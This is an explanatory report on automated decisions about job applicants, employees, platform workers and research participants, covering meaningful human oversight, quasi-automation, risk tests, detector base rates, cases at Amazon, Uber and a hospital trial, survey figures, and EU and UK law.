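# Automated Decisions About Staff and Research Participants: Human Oversight, Ethics Review and Accountability

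## What is an automated decision about a person, and what counts as oversight?

An automated decision about a person is a decision that software makes, or largely prepares, from data about that person. Employers use such software to sort job applications, assign shifts, measure output, and suspend or dismiss people. Researchers use it to recruit participants, assign them to treatments and hold conversations with them. The software is often a machine-learning model, but it can also be a short list of fixed rules. An automated decision system is any software of either kind that turns data about a person into a score, ranking, recommendation or action that affects that person.

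Human oversight is the usual safeguard against bad automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. A person can do this at different moments, some of them too late to prevent harm to the individual.

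### One job application, step by step

Someone who applies for a graduate scheme in Britain may be one of thousands of applicants. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spent most of 2025 asking employers how they automate hiring. Its *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 roles, far more than its recruiters could read carefully.

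The company first collects data by giving everyone who meets the basic requirements an assessment of personality traits it considers desirable for the role. Somebody has already decided, before anyone takes the assessment, that personality is worth measuring and which traits are desirable. Other employers collect data from CVs, game-like skills tests or written interviews with a chatbot.

In a worked example in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, the hiring manager sets the desired personality types, behaviours or skills in advance, and the software then calculates an overall "fit" score for each candidate. Recruiters also choose the weights, for instance how much adaptability counts relative to resourcefulness.

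Next, a threshold sets the minimum pass mark. The hiring manager or the personnel department may have chosen it, or the vendor, if nobody changed the default. Vendors tend to hold their customers responsible. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday, an American company whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, told a court in November 2026 that each customer switches on and configures the disputed screening features. For most applicants, nothing later in the process matters as much as the threshold. If 500 out of 10,000 people pass, 9,500 are rejected, and a small change to the threshold could let hundreds of them through without anyone having opened an application.

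The tool ranks the candidates above the mark. This ranking works as a recommendation, and hiring managers invite people from the top. The tool sends candidates below the mark a pre-written rejection email, without a separate recommendation.

The two remaining steps are notice and appeal. According to the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), an employer that leaves such a decision to software must tell applicants so and explain how the tool works, and a rejected applicant can contest the result and ask for a person to review it. Applicants need these protections because even very accurate software makes mistakes. The draft guidance in the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* gives the example of an employer with 20,000 applicants, whose software is 99.9% accurate but still likely to eliminate 20 suitable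 people. Those 20 have a fair chance of noticing, because the software removes only people who lack the published minimum criteria and anyone can check their own CV against them, whereas a candidate with a low personality score has no such way to check it. Most of the privacy information that the ICO reviewed was also too general to tell candidates how the employer was using their data.

So people made choices at almost every step, but nobody looked at the individual case. The ICO does not accept the earlier choices as a substitute for doing so. Its *Meaningful human involvement* argues that design work happens long before any decision about a real candidate and so cannot alter a specific outcome. That seems right as an account of oversight, but the design choices still matter a great deal to the later question of who was responsible for the result.

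Simple yes-or-no screening questions are hard to classify. If an applicant answers "no" when asked whether they have the right to work in the UK, the software rejects the application immediately. The ICO does not count this as a decision, because the software applies a static rule and evaluates nothing. That distinction is legally reasonable, but the applicant is still rejected without anyone reading the application, and the ICO's own draft guidance lists wrongly deciding that someone has no right to work in the country as a risk of hiring software.

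### Where the person stands

The hiring example leaves room for several arrangements, which differ in when a person acts and what that person can still change.

| Arrangement | What the person does | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decision | Takes no meaningful part before the decision takes effect | The tool emails a rejection to everyone below the pass mark |
| Decision support | Makes the decision, using the software's output as one source among others | A recruiter reads every candidate's answers, score and CV, then decides |
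| Review before the action ("human in the loop") | Approves, changes or rejects what the software proposes | The tool lists proposed rejections and a recruiter must confirm each one |
| Monitoring during operation | Watches the run of decisions and can correct or stop the system | An analyst notices a jump in rejections of older applicants and switches the tool off |
| Review after a complaint | Re-examines a decision that has already taken effect | A recruiter reopens the file of a candidate who objects |

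An employer has reasons to combine these kinds of oversight. The EDPS considers oversight of the running system the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. But someone who reviews cases one at a time may miss a pattern that appears only across thousands of them, which monitoring is meant to detect. Review after a complaint covers only the people who complain, and in hiring it has to happen before the vacancy is filled.

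Decision support and solely automated decisions are distinct in principle but can be hard to tell apart in practice. The ICO describes a hiring manager who sees each candidate's answers alongside a red, amber or green rating. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but actually reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, while the successful candidate received a proper human assessment. One hiring process can therefore contain both arrangements, with human review least likely for the candidates who most need a second opinion.

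Employers often seem to make automated decisions without realising it. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to its findings, the regulator contacted 37 employers, most of which thought it unlikely that they were making automated decisions, and concluded that 16 of them probably were. These figures are weak evidence of how many employers do so nationally, because the ICO picked organisations that already appeared to use the tools, and its *Recruitment rewired* relies on information they volunteered rather than on an audit. The exercise does show that an employer can sincerely misdescribe its own process.

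### Quasi-automation

Some years before the ICO wrote about the red-candidate situation, the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner called it "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019). In quasi-automation, a person approves the output of an otherwise fully automated system without examining it.

Wagner worked from cases outside the workplace. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long for an emergency that lasts two seconds. EU border guards have on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and Wagner thought it very unlikely that an officer would ignore a computer's suggestion to search someone. Facebook's contract moderators had a few seconds for each image. Published driving studies support the first case, but the claim about border officers relies on conversations with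 people who knew the field, and parts of the Facebook account rely on anecdotal reports. Still, it is plausible that in all three cases a named person carries the responsibility but has very little control.

To recognise quasi-automation, Wagner proposed looking at seven things:

- how much time the person has for the task;
- how well qualified the person is;
- how much legal liability falls on the person if the system fails;
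- what support the person gets in doing demanding work;
- how far the person must adapt to the system, when the system should serve the person;
- whether the person can see all the relevant information;
- whether the person has the authority to change the decision, and regularly does so.

Wagner treats heavy personal liability as a warning sign because it suggests that the organisation keeps someone in the process mainly to take the blame. The last item is ambiguous, because a reviewer who hardly ever disagrees may be approving outputs without properly checking them, or may be supervising a system that is hardly ever wrong. The override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject) is not enough by itself to tell which.

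Wagner's legal worry was that the special rules for automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, apply only when no human takes part. A company might then escape the safeguards, including any right to an explanation, by adding a clerk at the end of the process. He acknowledged that European data protection authorities had anticipated this and said that token involvement would not count. British law now refers expressly to "meaningful human involvement", which in substance means review by someone with the authority, competence, time and information to reach a different result. The loophole is therefore narrower in law than it looked in 2019, but it survives in practice in another form, because the employer is the first to classify its own process. Many of the employers that the ICO spoke to believed that they were using decision support,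 so they had not set up the safeguards that automated decisions require.

The EDPS has since adopted Wagner's term and proposes a way to avoid the problem of self-classification. It advises organisations to presume that a process is automated when operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. It also reflects a concern about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it, which can affect conscientious reviewers as well as idle ones.

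### Staff and research participants

Algorithmic management is the use of software to recruit workers, assign their tasks, and monitor, evaluate and discipline them, wholly or partly in place of managers. *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, by the British employment lawyers Atkinson and Collins (2024), describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices direct workers from item to item and track them minute by minute. Managers warn or dismiss workers whose figures show they are too slow, and according to Atkinson and Collins, these managers carry out the algorithm's recommendations more than they exercise judgement. At Uber, software warns drivers and logs them off for breaking rules on accepting and cancelling trips. A team of employees investigates suspected fraud before closing a driver's account, but Atkinson and Collins regard this step as little more than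 symbolic. Their pamphlet comes from a labour-movement think tank and argues for new workers' rights, so it is best read as the case against these systems.

Job applicants, employees and platform workers rely mainly on employment law, equality law and data protection law. Atkinson and Collins add health and safety law and collective bargaining. They consider all of these inadequate, partly because the people most exposed to algorithmic management often lack the employment status that brings protection.

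Research participants have different protections. The main American rules are the Common Rule, a policy that many federal departments share. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines a "human subject" as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. It defines research as a systematic investigation that aims to contribute to generalizable knowledge. An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), examines covered studies before they start, and participants ordinarily give informed consent.

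The two traditions have separate histories. Research ethics grew out of scandal. Experiments on concentration camp prisoners led to the Nuremberg code, and in the Tuskegee study researchers kept effective syphilis treatment from poor Black men in the rural United States so as not to interrupt their project. In 1979 a national commission set out three principles in HHS's *The Belmont Report*: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Common Rule followed in 1991, according to Columbia University's *Human Subjects Research Regulations*. Labour law came out of factory legislation and trade union bargaining, and data protection law out of unease about computer files in the 1970s. The research rules depend largely on purpose, since the commission treated research and ordinary practice as separate activities, a division that Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of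 the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call the "segregation model". The workplace rules depend largely on the relationship between the parties. Neither set depends simply on which software is in use. A personality test can therefore fall under research rules when a university tries it on volunteers, under workplace rules when an employer uses it to reject applicants, and under both when federally funded academics run a trial on real applicants. An American company that tests a dispatch algorithm on self-employed drivers, for its own use and without federal involvement, may largely escape both.

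### Permission beforehand and answering afterwards

In ethics review, a researcher describes a planned study to a board, which can approve it, refuse it or impose conditions before it begins. Under the Common Rule, federally supported research that needs this approval cannot start until the institution has certified that the board has approved it.

Employers do not usually need such permission to install a screening tool. The nearest equivalent in European and British law is an impact assessment, a written review, done before a system is used, of its risks and the measures against them. But employers normally carry it out themselves, and some in the ICO's exercise had not completed one before they began.

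Staff depend more heavily on accountability, which means that somebody must explain a decision after it has taken effect, correct it if it was wrong, and bear the legal consequences. Approval does not remove this duty, since a study that a board has passed can still injure someone. Under the ICO's draft guidance, an employer is responsible for the software it uses to process applicants' data, even if another company built it. American courts are still deciding how far the builder is responsible as well. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge in the case against Workday let discrimination claims go forward because it was plausible that employers had handed the company their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Workday replies that it "made none of the decisions" the applicants complain about.

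## Which decisions about staff and research participants carry the most risk?

No employer has enough managers to review every decision its software makes, and many of those decisions don't need review. A worker given an inconvenient lunch break by a rota tool can usually swap with a colleague, but a courier whose account is closed by mistake by a delivery app stops earning at once. Five factors help to separate high-risk decisions from low-risk ones: how severe the harm of a mistake is, whether anyone can undo it, how many people one error affects, whether the person learns of the decision, and whether they can contest it.

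### Five tests of risk

Severity is what the person loses if the decision is wrong. At work this is mostly income and career prospects, while in a medical study it can be health or life. Some losses are harder to see. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, looks at employees who already have strained jobs, where the demands on them exceed their resources. Those whose performance is monitored by a computer program tend to report more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family. A survey taken at one moment cannot show that monitoring caused the exhaustion, since employers may choose to monitor the most exhausting jobs. Still, the link is a reason not to treat a performance score as harmless just because nobody has lost a job over it.

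Whether a mistaken decision can be reversed depends on the kind of loss and how quickly someone acts. An employer can repay docked wages, but it cannot easily give a rejected applicant a job that someone else now holds, and nobody can take back a dose of a drug. A courier suspended for an hour misses a couple of deliveries, but one suspended for three months may be unable to pay the rent. Companies can therefore make some mistakes easier to reverse by answering complaints quickly.

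Software differs from a bad manager most in how many people it affects. A bad manager is usually unfair to only one team, while a wrong setting applies to everyone the software processes. When employers rent the same product, the same error can affect a person at each of them. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject a fifth of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 3 in 10,000 good applicants are rejected by all five, compared with a fifth if they all use one model that makes the same mistakes everywhere.

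There is some evidence that this happens. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) summarises a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithm screened for 156 employers. The researchers found clear racial disparities and a "systemic rejection" rate of 10%. The vendor's bias audits had shown no problem because they pooled the results. Some of those applicants would presumably have been rejected everywhere whatever the screening method, so the 10% does not measure the harm of sharing a model.

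People do not always learn that a decision was made about them, or that software was involved. A dismissed worker may not know about the software behind the dismissal, and someone whom a recruitment tool never invites to a clinical trial may not know that they were passed over. *Algorithmic management*, by the service workers' union federation UNI Europa, reports that 34% of the workers surveyed did not know whether such tools were in use at their workplace. Most respondents worked in telecommunications and information technology, so the figure does not describe European workers in general. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports that more than half of managers say they told staff about digital technologies at work, but fewer than half of workers say they were told, and only 18% recall a detailed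 explanation.

To contest a decision, a person needs to reach somebody who can change it. An article on the website of SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, describes the case of a Mr Castillo, who worked at Amazon's New York warehouse and whose disability payments stopped without explanation. His wife's calls and emails to Amazon's automated systems often got no result. Only a conversation with a personnel officer got the payments restored, and after that she mostly reached phone menus and automatic replies again.

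Scoring each test and adding up the scores would be a mistake, because prompt notice does not make up for a fatal dose, and even a generous appeals procedure is little use to people who do not know there is anything to appeal.

### How the decisions compare

The entries below are judgements about typical cases, and a particular employer or study may do better or worse.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Reach of one error | Does the person learn of it? | Can the person contest it? |
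|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | | | | | |
| Screening applications | Moderate: a lost chance of work | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Very wide, sometimes across employers | Of the rejection, seldom of the reason | Sometimes on paper, seldom in practice |
| Scoring interviews | Moderate | Rarely, for the same reason | Wide: for example, everyone with a certain accent | Seldom of the score | Hard without seeing the score |
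| Setting shifts and pay | Small each time, but it adds up | Pay yes, lost evenings no | Wide: often a whole workforce | Of the result, seldom of the formula | Through a manager or union, where there is one |
| Performance scores | Low at first, high if they lead to discipline | Yes, until somebody acts on them | Wide: everyone on the same measure | Often not | Hard without the underlying data |
| Discipline | Moderate | Usually, by withdrawing the warning | Everyone under the same rule | Yes | Often, through a grievance procedure |
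| Dismissal | High: income, sometimes a home or visa | Partly, by reinstatement or compensation | Everyone under the same rule | Yes | Often, but usually afterwards |
| Deactivation | High: all income from the platform at once | Yes, but earnings stop meanwhile | Wide: every account the check covers | Yes, often with a vague reason | Often only through a support desk |
| **Research** | | | | | |
| Recruitment and exclusion | Low, or high if the study offers a needed treatment | Rarely, once enrolment closes | Wide, including later patients unlike those studied | Often not | Seldom |
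| Assignment to treatment | Depends on the treatments | Depends on the treatments | Up to the whole trial | Of the procedure, often not of the result | By leaving the study |
| Dosing or message timing | Slight for a reminder, possibly fatal for a drug | Often not, for a drug | Everyone on the same algorithm | Sometimes only from symptoms | By leaving, which is too late for a dose already given |
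| Safety alerts | High: care that comes late or is wrong | Often not | Every patient the software watches | Rarely | Hardly ever |
| Withholding payment online | Low for each task | Yes, by paying | Everyone who fails the same check | Yes | By appealing to the researcher or platform |

Mistakes in dismissal, deactivation, drug dosing and safety alerts are the most dangerous to an individual. Mistakes in screening and exclusion from studies are dangerous because each looks small, there can be thousands of them, and the people affected rarely find out. An employer that waits for complaints will hear about wrongly closed accounts but very little about wrongly rejected applications, so someone needs to check screening decisions for errors even when nobody complains.

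Two of the milder decisions, scoring performance and withholding payment, are riskier than they look because they can affect later decisions. A manager may use a performance score to justify a warning or a dismissal, and a manager who trusts a wrong score will dismiss the wrong person, however carefully they conduct the dismissal. A withheld payment may be only a dollar or two, but on some platforms each rejected task also lowers the participant's approval rating, which other researchers use to decide who may join their studies.

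Assigning participants to treatments is an unusual case, because people in a randomised trial have agreed to let chance decide. The risk increases when the software does more than pick at random, as in adaptive trials that shift the odds towards whichever treatment is doing better.

### Why an accurate detector can accuse mostly innocent people

Fraud detection often comes before a dismissal or deactivation, and its error rates are easy to misread. Suppose a company has 10,000 workers and 1% of them commit fraud. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

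- Guilty workers: 100, of whom the detector flags 95.
- Innocent workers: 9,900, of whom the detector flags 495.
- Workers flagged in total: 590, of whom 495, or 84%, are innocent.

Innocent workers outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small percentage of the innocent produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the guilty. Statisticians call the guilty share, here 1%, the base rate. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 95% of workers correctly, but a detector that never flagged anybody would classify 99% correctly.

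If *p* is the share of workers who commit fraud, *s* the share of fraudsters whom the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent workers whom it wrongly flags, then the innocent share of those flagged is (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*]. With the same detector, that share is 84% when 1% of workers commit fraud and 32% when 10% do. So an employer cannot judge from a vendor's error rates alone whether it is safe to act on a flag. With fraud at 1%, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the flagged workers to be guilty.

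A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If investigators examined the 590 cases independently of the detector, but with the same error rates, they would uphold the accusation against about 90 guilty workers and 25 innocent ones, so the innocent share would drop to about 22%. This is a good argument for having a person investigate before an account closes, but it fails if the investigator only rereads the data that misled the software.

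Repeated checks increase a worker's risk of being wrongly flagged. If a monthly check wrongly flags 5% of innocent workers at random, 46% of all innocent workers will be flagged at least once within a year. However, errors are often not random and may fall on the same people every time. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* lists documented harms of automated management, including facial recognition that is less accurate for darker skin and productivity tools that misclassify breaks as inefficiency.

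In Britain, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier in Oxfordshire, had to pass a check of this kind by sending selfies through the app to confirm his identity. Uber removed him from the platform in 2021, citing continued mismatches between the photographs. He claimed race discrimination, with funding from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union. He needed their support to get compensation, which Uber paid in a 2024 settlement. By then it had restored his account and he was working for the company again. Uber denied that automated face checks were the reason he lost access and said that people review such cases. Because of the settlement, no tribunal decided who was right, unlike in the Dutch cases that drivers for Uber and its rival Ola took to judgment.

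### Warnings and dismissals at Amazon in Baltimore

At Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore, the dispute was over whether a person took part in the dismissals at all. It began when a worker dismissed for missing his targets complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. He said the real reason was legally protected activity, and later withdrew the complaint. A lawyer for Amazon answered it in a September 2018 letter, which the technology site The Verge obtained and published the following year.

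The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", according to extracts on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. Two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within 12 months automatically triggered a termination notice, according to a passage of the letter quoted by the NZ Herald. CBS News reports that the warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly a tenth of its workforce.

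Amazon first replied that supervisors could override the process, that it retrained workers who fell behind, and that it changed the targets only when more than 75% of a site's workers were meeting them. In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company later says it is "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismisses employees, and that its own lawyer's statements were an error it was trying to correct with the board.

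The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Software can issue a termination notice that a supervisor has the power to stop, and the letter, as KUOW reports it, allowed for some human judgement. Managers went round each day to ask about unexplained absences from workstations, and could stop a warning if they accepted the worker's excuse. But they were deciding about one warning at a time, and a manager who let a minor one stand may not have realised that it was the sixth. The share of termination notices that supervisors stopped would give a first clue to their role. If it was a third, they were plainly making decisions, but a share near zero would not show whether they were, and no figure could show whether the targets were fair.

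Amazon's workers and management still disagree about the basic facts. *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (The Brussels Times, 2026) covers a report on a visit by members of the European Parliament. Workers told the members that opaque algorithms keep raising targets, while management denied monitoring individual employees at all.

### A hospital alert that may have done harm

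In research, software can do harm without making the final decision. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, Yale University, 2021) reports a trial of a program that detected signs of sudden kidney damage in hospital patients' blood results. The trial included 6,030 patients in six hospitals. The program showed doctors a pop-up alert for about half of the patients, chosen at random, and no alert for the others.

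The alerts, which were pop-ups that only drew attention to a test result, made no clear difference across all six hospitals. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worse kidney damage, needed dialysis or had died, compared with 20.9% of those without alerts. But in the two hospitals that did not train doctors, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% without alerts. This result is disturbing, but it could be partly chance, because these two hospitals treated only a small share of the patients and nobody has established why the alerts might have been dangerous there.

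This study does badly on four of the five tests. The possible harm was death, which is irreversible. Because the ethics board had waived individual consent, patients would not ordinarily have known about the alerts or been able to object. The researchers had limited only the alerts' reach. They also had a comparison group, without which the extra deaths would have been very hard to notice. An employer that switches on a new scoring tool for its whole workforce on the same day has no such group.

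### How common the systems are

According to the European Parliament's resolution, estimates of the share of European companies that use algorithmic management range from a quarter to 80%. Desmarais (2025) traces the lower figure to a study by the agency Visionary Analytics for the European Commission. The upper figure comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

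These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It covers 15 uses of software, including drawing up work schedules and recording working time, and the software need not involve AI. The differences between countries are much larger for the riskier uses. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports from the same survey that 67% of American firms use software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4% in the four European countries and 1% in Japan. Software monitors the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails in 55% of American firms and 6% of European ones. A French company with a rota tool and an American one with automated sanctions both count as users, so the figures for sanctions are a far better guide to risk than the totals.

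Two different European figures of 42% are easy to confuse. One is about workers. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, used Eurofound's 2024 survey of working conditions. It found that 42.3% of EU workers said a computer program monitored their performance, allocated their tasks or determined when they worked. The study's model suggested that this could rise to 55.5% in the medium term. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reported this as a rise expected within five years.

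Even the 42.3% depends on how one counts. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector* (2026), which uses the same survey but covers only employees, finds that a program monitors 19%, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the hours of 10%. These add up to 47%, so a total of 42% would mean that hardly anybody experienced more than one of the three. The two analyses probably counted different answers as a yes. Eurofound's includes people who said that a program did these things only "to some extent".

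The other 42% is the share of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies that use AI or algorithmic management for any purpose, most commonly customer service. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) attributes the figure to a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36% of the companies using such tools use them to monitor performance and productivity. If that reading is right, about 15% of all the companies surveyed do so. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, describe the survey correctly, but the line introducing their article could leave readers thinking that 42% of employers use AI for staffing decisions.

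The other surveys' results differ again, largely because their questions and respondents differ. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, designed one of them, the AIM-WORK survey, to represent people of working age in every EU country. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports the survey's size, and Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports its result on working time.

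| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD employer survey, June to August 2024 | 6,047 mid-level managers in firms with 20 or more staff, six countries | Firms using at least one of 15 kinds of software | 90% in the US, 79% in four EU countries, 40% in Japan |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | More than 36,600 people face to face, 35 countries | Workers whom a program monitors, gives tasks or schedules | 42.3% in the EU |
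| Special Eurobarometer 554, April to May 2024 | About 26,000 people, all EU countries | Workers who report such tools at their workplace | 51.3% |
| Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks, May to October 2024 | Safety or personnel managers at 41,458 workplaces with five or more staff, EU and three neighbours | Workplaces using such systems | 14.5% in the EU |
| AIM-WORK, 2024 to 2025 | More than 70,000 workers, all EU countries | Workers whose working time a device allocates automatically | 24% |
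| Flash Eurobarometer, published October 2026 | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies | Companies using AI or algorithmic management for any purpose | 42% |

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend heavily on how the survey questions are worded. In Germany, 78% of firms use it according to the OECD survey, but only 16.5% according to the survey on emerging risks. De Micheli and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the OECD's broader question. Denmark has the highest share of affected workers in one of the two worker surveys they compare, but is below the EU average in the other. The narrower questions about sanctions, monitoring and working time are more useful than any of the totals for judging the risk to an individual.

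None of these surveys measures how often the software is wrong, and they rely on employers' own reports of how often it acts alone. In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were reported as fully automated. These answers may be unreliable, because many of the British employers that the ICO contacted said the same about hiring and were probably mistaken.

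### What managers gain

Managers who use the tools mostly like them. In the OECD survey, 60% said their decisions had improved, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. Three-quarters of the companies in the Eurobarometer survey expected AI and algorithmic management to improve job quality. Workers can also gain. De Micheli and colleagues mention software that enforces legal limits on working time, and consistent rules may protect staff from a manager's favouritism.

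Managers in the United States commonly believe that the software makes decisions less biased, while those in Europe and Japan are more likely to see no effect or more bias. Nearly two-thirds of all users had at least one concern about the software. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic.

These are opinions, and managers are not well placed to judge how accurate the tools are. A recruiter finds out how the people she hired perform, but not how the applicants the software rejected would have performed.

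## When does European and British law require a human to take part?

EU law generally forbids employers from leaving an important decision about a person entirely to software, with three exceptions. British law followed the same rule until February 2026. Since then, it has generally allowed such decisions as long as the person affected can ask a human to review the result. Newer EU laws add duties for AI systems and for the apps that manage couriers and drivers, but most workers cannot rely on these laws yet.

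One case helps to compare these rules. A recruiter at a retail chain opens a list of 400 applicants for a trainee scheme. A machine-learning tool has scored their answers to a questionnaire and coloured 340 names red. The recruiter knows the job well and has the authority to invite anyone on the list. She clicks "reject all red" without opening any applications, and the tool sends 340 rejection emails.

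| Rule | Decisions covered | What a person must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Take a meaningful part beforehand or, under an exception, usually review on request | In force since 2018, with a change under negotiation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Decisions that high-risk AI systems make or support | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
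| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Decisions about platform workers that software makes or supports | Take every decision to suspend or terminate, and review decisions on request | Four of 27 countries met the deadline |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Review on request, with stricter rules for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |

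### The general European rule

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Although worded as a right, it works as a prohibition, so an employer can break it even if no applicant objects. It can apply to a formula that adds up points for each answer as well as to a machine-learning model.

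A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Rejecting a job application usually changes no existing legal right, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with similarly serious consequences. Scheduling someone's lunch break at an inconvenient time would not normally be serious enough. Performance scores are harder to classify because their effects may come only later.

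Whether the recruiter's rejections were "solely" automated depends on what she did before clicking. In joint guidelines covering token involvement, the EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 that oversight must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision, and who considers all the relevant data. The recruiter has the authority and competence, but she considered only a colour, so her 340 rejections are very probably solely automated. The 60 remaining candidates may be in a different position if she reads their applications.

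That does not yet make the rejections unlawful, because Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because applicants who expect to lose the job if they refuse are not choosing freely. Employers are more likely to argue that the automated decision was necessary for a contract. The 2018 guidelines give this argument some support. They describe an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first removing irrelevant applications automatically.

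The retail chain would struggle to use that argument. At three minutes each, reading the 340 red applications would take 17 hours, which is tedious but possible. With 30,000 applications, it would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one person. Even then, the employer would have to explain why this particular tool was necessary. A large number of applications may justify automatically checking for a required qualification, but it is a much weaker justification for scoring personality.

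An employer that relies on a contract or on consent to justify a solely automated decision must still let the applicant obtain human intervention afterwards, express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions more tightly when they use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

### When the score is the decision

The retail chain could reply that the software only produced a number and that the recruiter made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, made a similar argument before the EU's Court of Justice. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her credit score, which estimated how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers decided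 what to do with it.

In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges were worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

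Under the ruling, the recruiter's click between the score and the rejection email does not take the process outside Article 22. If she relies heavily on the score, the employer can hardly describe it as mere preparation. However, SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account and sold them to lenders, whereas a vendor of hiring software often processes data on the employer's instructions, which makes the employer responsible for both the score and the rejection. The ruling matters more to a vendor that builds its own profiles of candidates and offers them to many employers.

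The court did not specify how heavily a decision must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A recruiter who rejects 338 of the 340 candidates the software marked red would have a similar rejection rate, but she might have read every file and agreed with the software. Records of which files she opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than the rejection rate alone.

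### What made Uber's reviewers symbolic

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a challenge by four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that for three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

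A lower court had sided with Uber on this point in 2021, accepting its account that a specialist team examined the cases. The appeal judges wanted more than the existence of a team, and found the reviewers' part little more than symbolic on the evidence before them. An employer that wants to rely on human involvement should therefore be able to prove it with records of what the reviewer saw, did and was allowed to change.

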